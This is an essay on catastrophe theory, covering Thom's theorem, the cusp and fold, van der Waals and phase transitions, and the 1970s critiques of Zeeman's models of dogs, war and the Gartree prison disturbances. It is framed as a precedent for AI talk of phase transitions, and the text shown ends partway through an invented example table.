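# Catastrophe theory in the 1970s as a precedent for talk of phase transitions in AI

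## The mathematics of sudden jumps

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that classifies the ways a smooth change in causes can produce an abrupt change in effects. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s and set it out in 1972 in *Stabilité structurelle et morphogénèse*, a book largely about how embryos take shape. Christopher Zeeman's article *Catastrophe Theory* brought it to the general public in the April 1976 *Scientific American*. The article used the same few geometrical forms to describe buckling beams, boiling water, angry dogs, stock market crashes and decisions to go to war. Zeeman, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, expected the most important uses to come in biology and the social sciences. A "catastrophe" in the theory is a sudden jump and need not be a disaster; Tim Poston, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Catastrophe Theory*,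 points to the French phrase for leaving in a rush, *partir en catastrophe*.

By 1977 critics were objecting that many of these models did not meet the conditions of the theorem behind them. Artificial intelligence researchers have since adopted similar terms, writing of abilities that emerge in large models, phase transitions during training, and tipping points in behaviour. To judge whether these terms explain anything, one has to know which quantity jumps, what drives it, whether anyone measured both, how one moves the other, and what result would have counted against the account. Physicists can answer all of these questions for a buckling beam or a pot of boiling water, and their answers give a standard for the harder cases.

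### Low points that vanish

The *state variable*, x, is the quantity whose sudden change needs explaining, such as the angle of a beam. *Control variables*, such as load or temperature, change smoothly and drive x. The *potential*, V, is a smooth function, such as energy, that assigns a height to every value of x, and its shape changes with the controls. A system with enough friction slides downhill on this curve until it comes to rest at a low point. It could also balance on a hilltop, but the slightest nudge would dislodge it. The usual assumption, stated in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003), is that state variables change quickly and control variables slowly, so the system is almost always at a low point, which moves as the controls change.

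The simplest jump needs one control variable, a. The potential V = x³/3 − ax has slope x² − a, so for positive a it has a minimum at x = √a and a maximum at x = −√a. As a falls from 1 to 0.25, these points move from x = ±1 to x = ±0.5. They meet at a = 0, and for negative a the curve has no level point. A system that rested at the minimum then has to leave, however slowly a changed, though the formula doesn't determine where it goes. Mathematicians call this the *fold*.

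With a second control variable, b, there is somewhere to land. The *cusp* has the potential

V = x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2,

and its level spots solve x³ − bx − a = 0. A cubic equation of this kind generally has either one real solution or three. One solution means a single valley; three mean two valleys with a ridge between them. The number changes where a valley and the ridge merge, and there the curvature, 3x² − b, must vanish along with the slope. So b = 3x², and putting this into the cubic gives a = −2x³. Then a² = 4x⁶ and b³ = 27x⁶, hence

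27a² = 4b³.

On a plane with axes a and b, this equation gives a curve whose two branches meet at the origin in a sharp point, the cusp. The potential has two valleys between the branches and one everywhere else.

Now fix b at 3 and let a vary. The equation says that the branches lie at a = 2 and a = −2. These are the level spots in between:

| a | Lower valley | Ridge | Upper valley |
|---|---|---|---|
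| −2 | −2 | 1 (merged with upper valley) | 1 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 0.35 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 (merged with lower valley) | 2 |

If the state starts in the lower valley and a increases, x rises gradually from −2 to −1. When a passes 2, the lower valley disappears and the state jumps to x = 2. If a then decreases, the state drifts down the upper valley from 2 to 1, and drops back to x = −2 only when a falls past −2. Mathematicians and physicists call this lag *hysteresis*. When a is between −2 and 2, the state depends on history as well as on the controls. At a = 1, the upper valley is far deeper (V is about −4.06 there, against −0.61 in the lower one), yet a system that came up from below is still in the shallow valley, because the ridge between the valleys keeps it there.

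With b = −3, by contrast, the equation x³ + 3x = a has a single solution for every a, and moving a from −4 to 4 carries x from −1 to 1 without a break. At b = 0, x is the cube root of a, so moving a from −0.001 to 0.001 moves x from −0.1 to 0.1. A coarsely sampled plot would appear to show a jump, but x changes continuously and there is no second valley. For positive b the size of the jump is 3√(b/3), which shrinks to zero as b does. Zeeman called a the *normal factor* and b the *splitting factor*, because raising b moves the two valleys apart.

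### Rubber bands and beams

Zeeman built a toy that behaves this way. He pivoted a cardboard disk at its center, fastened two rubber bands to a point near the rim, pinned the free end of one band to a board and held the free end of the other. The state variable is the angle of the disk, and the two control variables are the coordinates of the end he held. Mostly the disk turns smoothly as the hand moves. In a region across the disk from the pinned end, it sometimes swings over suddenly, and the points where this happens form a diamond with a cusp at each of its four corners. When the hand crosses the diamond, the disk swings as the hand leaves, so on the way back it swings at the opposite edge.

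The potential here is known, because it is the energy of the stretched rubber. Dubois and Dufour (1974), in *La théorie des catastrophes. I. La machine à catastrophes*, worked it out for a rod of length 1 in place of the disk, bands of relaxed length 1 and a pinned end at distance 3 from the pivot. They wrote the energy from Hooke's law, by which the tension in a band grows in proportion to its stretch, and expanded it in powers of the angle. Shifting the angle removed the cubic term, and a smooth change of the two control coordinates turned the rest into the cusp polynomial plus higher-order terms. They then proved that dropping those terms leaves the shape near the cusp point intact. For cases with two valleys they had to add a rule, the "convention of perfect delay", which keeps the system in its valley until that valley disappears.

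Because the energy has an explicit formula, we can calculate where the valley at angle zero loses its curvature. For these lengths, it does so when the held end is z rod-lengths from the pivot, where z² = 1.5(1 + z), so z is about 2.19. Measuring that distance with a ruler could show the prediction to be wrong.

The case that matters to engineers is a beam that carries a load while under sideways compression, a problem that goes back to Leonhard Euler in the eighteenth century. Compression is the splitting factor and load the normal factor. Below a certain compression the beam has one resting shape, and above it the beam has two, one bowed up and one bowed down. In the worked example, an unloaded beam at b = 3 rests at x = 1.73, bowed upward. As a growing load pushes a down toward −2, the beam sags to x = 1 and then snaps to −2. Removing the load brings it back only to −1.73, still bowed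 downward, and it returns to the upward bow only if pushed from below until a passes 2. A strip of card held between two fingers shows the effect. An engineer can calculate a real beam's energy from the stiffness of the material and the weight it bears, and so compute the load at which it will snap downward. Rosser reports that even the theory's later critics accepted such uses in structural mechanics.

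### Thom's theorem and its conditions

Thom's theorem explains why systems as different as a beam and a rubber-band toy share a shape, and it applies to a wide class of systems. According to Zeeman, if a process minimizes or maximizes some function, and no more than four factors control it, then any singularity of the surface of resting states resembles one of seven forms. With two factors there are only folds and cusps. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Thom catastrophes* gives the formal version for families of functions with four parameters. A generic family of this kind (one without special coincidences) is stable, and near a critical point it behaves, up to sign and a change of variable, like one of the seven cases.

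The list is short because higher powers of x need more control variables to be stable. On its own, x⁴ is unstable, since adding a small bx² or ax term turns its flat bottom into an ordinary valley or splits it in two. The family x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2 already contains those disturbances, and a shift of x absorbs any cubic term, so a further small disturbance only moves the cusp. By the same reasoning, xᴺ needs N − 2 control variables, which makes one for x³ (the fold), two for x⁴ (the cusp), three for x⁵ (the swallowtail) and four for x⁶ (the butterfly). Three "umbilic" forms with two state variables complete the seven. Hassler Whitney had found the fold and the cusp by 1955, and Rosser credits Bernard Malgrange and John Mather with the rigorous proof of the general result.

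A very large number of state variables is no obstacle. The state might consist of billions of neurons, to take Zeeman's example, and near the singular point one could still pick a single variable that shows the jump, or at most two. This is the theorem's most surprising feature and the main reason it looked so promising for brains and societies. Its conditions are less accommodating:

- There must be a potential, a smooth function of the state and control variables.
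- The system must settle into the low points of that function, and do so quickly compared with the movement of the controls.
- There can be at most four control variables. With five, Rosser notes, the list grows to eleven, and beyond that it becomes infinite.
- The result is local. It describes the neighbourhood of a singular point and gives no information about the surface far away from it.
- It holds after a smooth change of coordinates. The axes on which someone measures load or fear may need bending and stretching before the standard polynomial fits.
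- Time cannot serve as a control variable. The theory supposes a landscape that depends on the controls alone, on which the state runs downhill, and a landscape that moves by itself with the clock breaks this.

Researchers applied the theorem more loosely. Zeeman, explaining why the seven forms matter most, counted three dimensions of space and one of time as the four controls of a common class of processes. Poston, who co-wrote a standard textbook on the subject, complained that social scientists often overlooked both the change of coordinates and the local nature of the result. Because the theorem allows a change of coordinates, a cusp in its sense need not obey 27a² = 4b³ in the units of measurement, so a poor fit to that formula does not refute the model. The theorem also gives no support to a good fit far from the singular point.

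Thom's result applies only if a system has a potential, which must be established separately. For the beam, it comes from elasticity. Zeeman left out this condition in his boldest sentence, which claims that whenever a continuous force has an abrupt effect "the process must be described by a catastrophe". This is false, because a system can also begin to oscillate, or turn chaotic, as a control variable changes. Mathematicians call any such change in the number or stability of resting states or cycles a *bifurcation*, and the seven forms are only some of the possible bifurcations. Zeeman knew this, and in the same article he cited the brain's alpha rhythm, a cycle, as evidence that no complete theory of brain dynamics yet existed.

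### Five signs

What can someone do who suspects a cusp but has no formula for the energy? Zeeman offered five signs to look for.

The behaviour has two modes over part of its range, as x does for b = 3 and a between −2 and 2. It jumps suddenly between them and shows hysteresis, with the upward jump at a = 2 and the downward jump at a = −2. The middle is inaccessible, because at b = 3 the system never rests at any x between −1 and 1. The behaviour also shows divergence, in which a tiny initial difference becomes a large final one. If a is held at 0.01 while b rises slowly from −3 to 3, the state ends near 1.73, but with a at −0.01 it ends near −1.73. The fold shows the first four of these signs but not divergence, which requires the cusp's second control variable.

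Zeeman wrote that if one of the signs turns up, one should look for the other four, and that a process with more than one of them is a candidate for description as a cusp. The signs are not conclusive, because two modes may reflect two kinds of individual in the sample, and a jump may be a steep but smooth rise sampled too coarsely. Hysteresis is less likely to be an artifact of measurement, but to see it someone must move the control variable up and then down again and record where the change comes each time. In many of the systems that people describe in these terms, the control variable has only ever moved in one direction.

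The signs also do not always appear together. Poston notes that some systems stay in a valley until it vanishes, while others move to whichever valley is deepest. In the worked example, a system of the second kind jumps at a = 0 in both directions, so it shows no hysteresis. Which rule applies depends on the mechanism, for instance on whether random jostling can carry the system over the ridge. Thom's theorem does not determine the rule.

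### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Water that boils at a fixed pressure changes its density abruptly at one temperature. Physicists call this a *phase transition*, a term with a stricter meaning than rapid change. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, gives the usual vocabulary. An *order parameter* is a measured quantity that tells the phases apart: density for liquid and gas, magnetization for a magnet. It jumps in a *first-order* transition, while in a *continuous* transition it changes without a jump but still not smoothly. Boiling is first-order, but as the pressure rises, the difference in density between water and steam shrinks until it disappears at the critical point, at about 647 kelvin and 22 megapascals, where the transition is continuous. Beyond this point there is no boiling, and water can go from liquid to vapour around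 the critical point without crossing a transition.

"Not smooth" is meant literally, so no finite system can have a phase transition. Statistical physics calculates the properties of a body from a sum over all its possible configurations, in which each contributes a term e^(−H/T), where H is its energy and T the temperature. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature, so any finite sum of them is also positive and smooth. The logarithm of that sum is therefore smooth too, and it gives the free energy, from which all the other bulk properties follow. Only an infinite sum can produce a true break. Kadanoff recounts that at a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals, the audience could not agree whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

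A litre of water holds about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. Because that number is finite, the water's jump is slightly rounded, but by far too little for any instrument to detect. In small systems the rounding is easy to see. Kadanoff describes a magnet at low temperature in an external field that goes from negative to positive. With few sites, the magnetization passes smoothly through zero. With more sites it rises more steeply, and with a great many a casual observer would call the change a jump.

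Physicists can therefore test for a phase transition by changing the size of the system and checking whether the curve sharpens as the theory predicts. Yuan (2026), in *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice*, applied this test to the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. He simulated cubes with between 4 and 10 sites along an edge and computed the Binder cumulant, a number based on a ratio of averages of the magnetization, for each. In a very large system this number is 0 above the critical temperature and 2/3 below it. In a small system it changes gradually from one value to the other, more steeply as the cube grows, and the curves for different sizes cross near the critical temperature. Yuan's curves crossed at about 4.51, in the model's units, against an accepted value of 4.5115. He also checked the peak in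 the magnet's response to an outside field, which should grow as the edge length to the power 1.96. His fit over edges of 4 to 20 sites gave 2.04, and he attributed the 4 per cent gap mostly to the small range of sizes.

Physicists call a change a *crossover* if it does not sharpen into a break as the system grows. Where they locate a crossover depends partly on their method, as Xu and Baggioli (2026) showed for fluids beyond the critical point in *Thermodynamic Crossovers in Supercritical Matter*. Other physicists had drawn lines there between a liquid-like and a gas-like region, usually through the places where some response of the fluid is greatest. Xu and Baggioli showed that the position of such a line depends on the path along which one looks for the maximum. They constructed infinitely many pairs of lines that meet the requirements proposed for one particular pair. In their simplest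 model, choosing a different path made the zone between the two lines about 22 times wider, with no change to the fluid. Adding a smooth term to the free energy also moved the lines. Neither of these changes moves a true transition.

### Boiling as a cusp

The equation that Johannes van der Waals published in 1873 connects catastrophe theory to the physics of phases. He corrected the ideal gas law for the room molecules take up, which reduces the volume open to them, and for their attraction to one another, which lowers the pressure on the walls. With pressure P, temperature T and volume v each measured as a multiple of its value at the critical point, the result is P = 8T/(3v − 1) − 3/v². For some pressures and temperatures this equation has three solutions for v, just as the cusp equation can have three solutions for x.

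Near the critical point the match is exact. Let t be the temperature's distance above critical, u the volume's and p the pressure's. Xu and Baggioli give the leading terms as h = 6tu + (3/2)u³, where h = 4t − p. Divide by 3/2 and rearrange:

u³ + 4tu − 2h/3 = 0.

This is x³ − bx − a = 0 with b = −4t and a = 2h/3. Cooling below the critical temperature is the splitting factor, and h, essentially a pressure difference, is the normal factor. Zeeman drew the surface with density on the vertical axis, liquid on the top sheet and gas on the bottom sheet. The critical point is where the pleat between them closes. Liquid can turn to vapour without boiling by following a path around the back of the pleat.

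Boiling normally lacks one of the five signs, hysteresis, because water boils and steam condenses at the same temperature and pressure. Zeeman accounted for this with *Maxwell's convention*, under which the system always settles in the deepest valley, and explained that the model is statistical and averages over many particles. With care, one can follow the surface further by heating liquid water well past its boiling point or cooling vapour below its dew point. Physicists used these states in bubble chambers and cloud chambers to detect particles. Johnston (2014), in *Thermodynamic Properties of the van der Waals Fluid*, calculated the limits of superheating and supercooling that the van der Waals equation implies. These limits are the edges of the cusp. The cusp therefore correctly predicts boiling, the critical point and the metastable states.

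The cubic gets the approach to the critical point wrong. When h is zero, it puts the volumes of liquid and gas at u = ±2√(−t), so the gap between the phases closes as the square root of the distance to the critical temperature, with an exponent of 1/2. Kadanoff's later survey, *Theories of Matter* (2010), reports that E. A. Guggenheim found an exponent of 1/3 in data for seven fluids. Two more recent measurements of liquid and vapour, listed in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems*, give 0.324 and 0.341. Theory agrees with these measurements. The critical point of water has the same exponents as that of the three-dimensional Ising model, as *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024) notes, and Yuan quotes a calculated value of 0.3264. The experimental values are less reliable than the calculated one, since *Conformal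 bootstrap* (2025) describes many of the experiments as about twenty years old and of middling accuracy, but none of these figures is close to 0.5. When the distance to the critical temperature falls by a factor of a hundred, van der Waals's gap shrinks tenfold, while the real one shrinks about four and a half times.

The error comes from the averaging. Van der Waals's equation is a *mean-field* theory, which treats each molecule as feeling the average pull of all the others and ignores local fluctuations in density. Close to the critical point, these fluctuations dominate, with patches of higher and lower density growing to every size. The mean-field approach also predicts a transition in a small finite system, where none can exist, and Kadanoff calls this a grave failure.

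No adjustment within catastrophe theory will produce an exponent of 0.33. A cusp whose controls vary smoothly with temperature always gives a square root, and a smooth change of coordinates turns one square root into another. An exponent of 0.33 means that the free energy of the real fluid is not smooth at the critical point, so the first condition of Thom's theorem fails where the theorem is supposed to apply. In this case physicists could see the failure because they could measure the order parameter to three digits and had a formula that gave a specific number.

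## Angry dogs and the outbreak of war

Zeeman's first example was a dog that is angry and frightened at the same time, although nobody has a formula for a dog like the ones physicists have for the energy of a beam or a fluid. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had argued that rage and fear both drive aggression in dogs, and that an observer can judge each from the animal's face. The wider the mouth or the barer the teeth, the greater the rage; the flatter the ears, the greater the fear. Zeeman used these two emotions as his control variables and the dog's behaviour as his state variable, ranking it from outright retreat through cowering, avoidance, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack.

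A dog that is only angry attacks, and one that is only frightened runs. Zeeman held that a dog that is both will either attack or flee, and is least likely to stay neutral, as it would if the two emotions simply cancelled. For each mixture of rage and fear, he drew a curve showing how likely each behaviour was. The curve has two peaks when both emotions are strong and one otherwise. The peaks for every mixture, together with the troughs between them, make up the pleated surface of the cusp.

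### Reading the jumps

Zeeman drew this surface without a formula for how rage and fear enter it. To see the jumps, we can supply one. Let R be rage and F fear, and in the cusp equation x³ − bx − a = 0 set a = 2(R − F) and b = R + F − 2, so that a is the balance between the emotions and b rises with their total. Positive x is aggression and negative x is submission. The numbers are arbitrary. Now hold rage at 2 and increase fear:

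| Fear | Aggressive state | Submissive state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | none |
| 1 | 1.52 | none |
| 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| 3 | 1 (about to vanish) | −2 |
| 4 | none | −2.38 |

The dog's aggression weakens only slightly until fear reaches 3. Then the aggressive state disappears and the dog bolts, which Zeeman called a flight catastrophe. If its fear then subsides, the dog stays submissive until fear falls to about 1.6, then attacks. The formula treats rage and fear symmetrically, so a dog with its fear fixed at 2 cowers under provocation until its rage passes 3, then suddenly attacks. When rage and fear rise equally, the dog stays neutral until both reach 1. Beyond that point it must become either aggressive or submissive, and a tiny imbalance between the two emotions determines which.

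Two dogs with the same expression can therefore behave in opposite ways if one was angry first and the other was frightened first. Zeeman accepted this and concluded that forecasting a dog's behavior requires knowing the recent history of its emotions as well as their present level. This is a real prediction, but the article reports no measurements of dogs. The proposed measurements also overlap, because bared teeth count as a sign of rage on one axis and as snarling on the other. Plotting the two against each other would show a relationship whether or not the model was right.

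Zeeman applied the same surface to human quarrels and to self-pity by changing the labels. In a quarrel, rising anger and fear close off rational discussion and leave only invective or apology. In the model of self-pity, the axes are anxiety and frustration. Sympathy fails to move the sufferer, but a sarcastic remark adds enough frustration to tip self-pity into anger.

### Two perimeters around a nest

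The control variables in Zeeman's fish model can be measured with a ruler. He proposed that the aggression of certain tropical fish, which keep permanent nesting sites on coral reefs, depends on the size of an intruder and the distance from the nest. A fish that meets a larger rival while foraging flees towards home until it reaches a "defence" perimeter, where it turns and fights. A fish that meets the rival at its nest chases it out to an "attack" perimeter, then goes back. Hysteresis implies that the defence perimeter is smaller than the attack perimeter. Zeeman also inferred that a larger intruder can come closer to the nest before the resident fights. Both predictions are inequalities, so they don't depend on a formula for the surface or a unit for measuring rage.

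Zeeman cited the observation that, in a mating pair, the partner nearer the nest defends it more vigorously. This is weak evidence for the cusp, since it would be true in any model where aggression rises smoothly towards the nest. The two perimeters, one where a fleeing fish turns to attack and one where a chasing fish turns back, are better evidence, although slow reactions could also produce them. Suppose a fish swims at 50 centimetres a second and takes half a second to respond. It turns 25 centimetres too close to the nest when fleeing inwards and 25 centimetres too far away when chasing outwards, so the perimeters differ by half a metre even without a pleat. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by moving a dummy intruder at several speeds. A gap due to slow reactions halves when the speed halves, while a gap due to a pleat remains however slowly the intruder moves.

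Biologists did apply the idea to real fish. In 1981 Colgan, Nowell and Stokes published a study of nest defence by pumpkinseed sunfish, presented in its title as an application of catastrophe theory. For *Dynamics of nest defense by male centrarchid fish*, Colgan and Brown snorkelled in an Ontario lake from May to July of 1981 and 1982, observing nesting males of the sunfish family from the egg stage until each male left his nest. They found that a male's defence depended on the stage his nest had reached, which they took as support for the theory of parental care.

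Neither of Zeeman's two axes represents the age of the brood. If defence changes as the eggs develop, the perimeters move from week to week. Testing a fish with an intruder moving inwards on one day and outwards a week later might then produce a false gap between the perimeters or mask a real one. A fair test has to measure both perimeters at the same nest and the same stage, using a slow intruder. If the defence perimeter were then as large as the attack perimeter, that would count against the model.

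### Threat and cost

In a 1975 chapter for social scientists, Isnard and Zeeman applied the cusp to war, and Zeeman included the model in his *Scientific American* article. Threat replaces the dog's rage, and cost replaces its fear. The state variable is the nation's action, ranked from full-scale attack through lesser measures such as blockade, then neutrality and appeasement, to surrender. When threat and cost are both high, public opinion often splits between hawks who want to attack and doves who want to give in.

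Unlike the dog model, the war model includes a force that keeps the system on its surface. Governments continually adjust their policy to gain support, so each moves towards the nearest peak of public opinion and stays there while that peak lasts. A threatened nation makes one concession after another and then, past some limit, declares war. A nation at war escalates as its costs rise and, past another limit, suddenly surrenders. Zeeman saw hysteresis in the delays before both decisions. Negotiation is the inaccessible middle behaviour. As examples of divergence, he cited conflicts in which two equally strong nations with similar public opinion move in opposite directions.

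In *Catastrophe Theory and the Study of War*, the political scientists Holt, Job and Markus (1978) noted that some wars start and escalate suddenly while others build up gradually, and that existing methods did not account well for either. A cusp can represent both, with gradual change in its smooth region and sudden jumps at its pleat.

One could also test how governments respond to public opinion. Suppose a country is at war, with 60 per cent of its people clustered around a peace settlement and 40 per cent around fighting on. A government that only takes small steps towards more support will keep fighting, because small steps towards peace would take it into unpopular middle ground. A government that follows the majority would have changed course when support for peace passed 50 per cent, and would show no hysteresis. Polls and the dates of policy changes could help to tell these governments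 apart. Elections complicate the test, because they can move a country's policy from one peak of support to the other while both still exist.

Governments do negotiate under high threat and high cost, and for this Zeeman had a larger model, the butterfly. It has four control variables and the slope

x⁵ − dx³ − cx² − bx − a.

With a and c at zero, b at −4 and d at 5, the slope is x(x² − 1)(x² − 4). The valleys at −2, 0 and 2 can stand for surrender, negotiation and attack. Zeeman called d the *butterfly factor*, because raising it makes room for the middle state, and c the *bias factor*, which tends to destroy that state. He did not identify either factor for the war model in the article. His rule was that two modes of behaviour call for a cusp and three for a butterfly, so a nation that attacks or surrenders fits the cusp and one that negotiates fits the butterfly. Unless somebody measures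 the butterfly factor separately and in advance, no policy can contradict the pair of models.

Zeeman and the psychotherapist J. Hevesi developed a butterfly model of anorexia nervosa, which has four control factors. Hunger is the normal factor, and abnormal attitudes to food are the splitting factor. The bias factor is loss of self-control, which Zeeman proposed to measure by weight loss. As it grows, a patient who only fasted begins to alternate between fasting and gorging. Reassurance during trance therapy is the butterfly factor, which opens a way back to normal eating. Zeeman reported that in a survey of 1,000 patients, only Hevesi's said they were completely cured. Even if the survey was sound, it is evidence about the therapy rather than the model, because reassurance might help patients whether or not the model is right.

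### Does the model only restate the jump?

The mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler used the war model as their example of what was wrong with such work. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978), they argued that the model's catastrophes appear to explain behaviour but only restate the fact that discontinuities exist. They judged its hypotheses ambiguous or far-fetched and found no deep mathematics in it. They also argued that Thom's theorem is inherently uninformative for applications, and that better and simpler tools are available.

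In a simpler model, a government declares war when the threat minus the cost rises above one level, and surrenders when that difference falls below a lower level. This produces sudden war, sudden surrender and the delay before each, without a surface or a theorem. The cusp model adds one claim, that the two levels move closer together as the stakes fall and finally meet. To check that claim, a historian would need to rate the threat and cost in many crises on common scales.

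No such scales exist, but the theory's defenders thought this mattered little. Saunders (1980), in *Applications in the social sciences*, considered it an advantage that catastrophe theory can work with data that researchers can only rank. He observed that we can tell when a person has become angrier, but that it makes little sense to call someone twice as angry. Isnard and Zeeman likewise aimed only to describe qualitatively the points where a small change in one variable causes a large change in another, so it would be unfair to fault them for failing to predict when a war begins.

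Ordering alone does not support the step they needed, though, because both the dog model and the war model start from a likelihood curve with two peaks, and the number of peaks depends on how the scale is divided. Suppose a pollster offers seven policies, ranked from surrender to attack, and gets two humps, with 10, 25, 10, 10, 10, 25 and 10 per cent. If the pollster splits each of the two popular answers into three finer ones that take about 8 per cent each, the humps disappear even though nobody has changed their mind. With physical energy, by contrast, stretching the axis moves a valley but cannot remove it. Sudden jumps and dependence on history also survive any relabelling, so they are much better evidence for the war model than a split in the polls.

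Two peaks in the curve do not show that each dog's behavior depends on its recent history, as the cusp model requires. A mixture of bold and timid dogs would give the same curve, and so would dogs that choose between attacking and fleeing more or less at random.

### When a cusp follows from the evidence

Zeeman admitted much of this himself. He called his account of the dog, the fish and the human moods "a phenomenological model only", which restated the question of why animals behave as they do without answering it. He then looked to the brain to explain what holds a dog to its most likely behaviour. An *attractor* is a state, or a cycle of states, to which a system returns after a disturbance. Because moods persist, Zeeman reasoned that the unknown neural mechanism behind them must be an attractor, probably in the limbic system, whose dense connections might let it act as a unit. In this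 model, when one attractor loses its stability, the brain moves suddenly to another.

Jean Petitot, a French defender of Thom's programme, conceded more. His *Sur le modèle historique de Thom-Pomian* (1978) described catastrophe models as local, qualitative and non-predictive, and allowed that the elementary ones often only repeat ordinary language. He thought most biological and social phenomena were too complex to model at any other level. He quoted Zeeman in support: "if there is a catastrophe level, then it is generally the deepest". That claim does not establish that a given phenomenon has a catastrophe level.

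Zeeman claimed that one can deduce the whole surface from the fact that behaviour has two modes for some values of the controls. Poston devoted a paper to the problem, *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* (1978). Two modes are not enough to deduce the surface. If the second control variable has no effect, and b stays at 3 as in the earlier worked example, the system still has two modes and hysteresis, but the edges of the two-state region run parallel and never meet in a cusp.

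The inference becomes sound if there is also evidence that the region with two modes has single-mode behaviour on every side but one, and if a smooth potential that depends only on the two controls governs the behaviour. Zeeman's dog meets the first condition, since a calm dog, or one with a single strong emotion, has one likely behaviour. The second condition is a large assumption. Along the edges of the pleat, the slope and curvature of the potential are both zero. In the worked cusp the third derivative is 6x, so it is 6 on the edge where the upper valley vanishes, at x = 1, and −6 on the edge where the lower valley vanishes, at x = −1. Neither edge can run out through the single-mode region, so the two must join into one line. The third derivative changes sign along this line, so it must be zero somewhere, and barring special coincidences that point is a cusp.

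Sussmann and Zahler were therefore slightly too severe about the mathematics. Common sense already implies that a boundary must separate jumps from smooth change. The smooth surface adds the modest conclusion that the jumps shrink to nothing as they approach the boundary, where otherwise they might have stopped at full size.

The critics were right to reject Zeeman's inference from two observed modes of behaviour to a potential controlled by rage and fear alone, and his appeal to the brain does not repair it. A persistent mood might be a cycle of states, and Zeeman knew that Thom's list does not apply to cycles. Another variable, such as hunger, training or the age of a brood, might determine whether an animal attacks or flees. In the war model, the government's search for support could in principle supply the force that the dog model lacks, but the peaks of support it is supposed to climb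 depend on the pollster's scale. Poston's own later encyclopedia entry places the theory's successes in physics, engineering and, increasingly, biology, where researchers had nonlinear models and precise data.

An experimenter could have tested the weak step directly by bringing the same dog to the same open mouth and flattened ears in two ways, once by frightening it when it was angry and once by provoking it when it was afraid. If the dog consistently attacked in the first case and cowered in the second, its behaviour would depend on its history, as a pleat requires. If it did the same thing both times, there would be no pleat at that point.

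## The Gartree prison disturbances

Unlike Zeeman's models of dogs and wars, the model in a study of Gartree, a high-security prison in Leicestershire for men serving long sentences, had measurements on its axes. In 1972 prisoners in many British prisons staged sit-downs and demonstrations with the support of a new prisoners' organisation, PROP (Preservation of the Rights of Prisoners). Gartree had serious disorder that year.

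Psychologists in the prison service were already trying to predict disturbances. Hugh Marriage compared 11 variables, including the size of a prison and the age and record of its inmates, with the extent of disturbances in men's prisons in the second half of 1972. The combination of long average sentences and young inmates gave the best prediction. Peter Shapland, the regional psychologist for the Midlands, borrowed an American criminologist's comparison of a prison to a bomb, which needs a strong casing, internal pressure and a detonator. He thought that prisons might already have measures of the pressure in their records of disciplinary reports, applications, sickness and sabotage. The detonator was most often something that the prisoners saw as an injustice.

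Marriage and Shapland then worked with Zeeman. The Prison Department's Directorate of Psychological Services issued the first version of the group's model as a report, *A model for prison disturbances* (1975). Zeeman published a short paper, *Prison disturbances* (1976), in the proceedings of an April 1975 conference in Seattle. Hall, Harrison and colleagues, including Zeeman, published the main article, *A Model for Institutional Disturbances*, in a psychology journal in May 1976.

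### Two indices and a curve

The model's state variable is disorder, which ranges from a quiet prison to a riot. Tension is the normal factor and alienation is the splitting factor. Disorder rises and falls gradually with tension when alienation is low, but when alienation is high, the prison stays quiet as tension grows and then erupts.

The cusp equation also implies that a more alienated prison should stay quiet under greater tension and then have a worse riot, and that tension would have to fall further before it calmed down. In the earlier worked example, raising b from 1 to 3 moves the edges from a = ±0.38 to a = ±2 and enlarges the jump. The prediction holds if alienation acts only as a splitting factor. If it also pushes prisoners directly towards disorder, the cusp tilts, and the most alienated prison may erupt first.

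The group measured both control variables from the prison's records. According to Rosser, the alienation index was punishment plus segregation (removal from other prisoners). The tension index was sickness plus applications to the governor plus welfare visits. The group plotted the two indices against each other for Gartree in 1972 and read two cusp surfaces into the scatter of points. If the two cusps were separate, they had twice as many adjustable parameters as one.

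This improved on the dog and war examples because clerks had recorded the numbers for other purposes. Nobody had to guess how angry or threatened a prison was, and another researcher could have repeated the count. Rosser defends much of applied catastrophe theory, but reported that critics attacked the variables as arbitrary and spurious and the statistics as improper, and concluded that "most of the criticism seems valid for this example".

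### What the indices measured

Adding sickness, applications and welfare visits gives one more visit the same weight as one more sick prisoner, and neither catastrophe theory nor psychology justifies that. Suppose that one week has 30 cases of sickness, 10 applications and 5 visits, a total of 45, and another has 15, 18 and 10, a total of 43. If visits count double, the totals become 50 and 53, and the second week is now the tenser one. Thom's theorem allows a researcher to stretch or bend the tension axis, but this never changes the order of the weeks, so it cannot correct a bad choice of weights.

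Another problem with the alienation index is that prisons punish and segregate people because of disturbances. *The Prison Riots*, a November 1972 article in a socialist magazine, reports that prisons punished men after that year's demonstrations despite PROP's threats, and that some lost as much as a year's remission. If a governor segregates the leaders of a riot, the index rises that week whether or not the prisoners were alienated beforehand. A plot would then show disorder at high alienation even if causation ran only from disorder to punishment. To guard against this, the group could have counted only punishments from before each disturbance, though earlier and smaller disturbances would still have affected the count.

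Staff also decide what goes into the records. An Australian study for the Criminology Research Council, *Predicting Major Prison Incidents*, covers the prisons of Victoria, which began reporting incidents by computer at the end of 1987. Officers reported 1,711 incidents in 1988 and 2,179 in the first nine months of 1989, a rise from about 143 to 242 a month. The study attributes the rise to officers getting used to the system. It also suggests that reports may fall as serious unrest grows, because demoralised staff avoid confrontations.

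Applications to the governor raise the same doubt. The Australian study describes an American course for prison staff that listed signs of rising tension. Some of these signs, such as more complaints and more requests for a change of work or housing, support the Gartree index. But the list also included prisoners avoiding contact with staff, which would presumably reduce applications. Tension could therefore raise or lower the index.

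### A curve drawn after the data

The cusp has the same weakness as the indices if someone positions it after seeing the results. The following invented figures describe eight weeks in an imaginary prison, with disturbances in weeks 4 and 7.

| Week | Alienation | Tension | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 30 | no |
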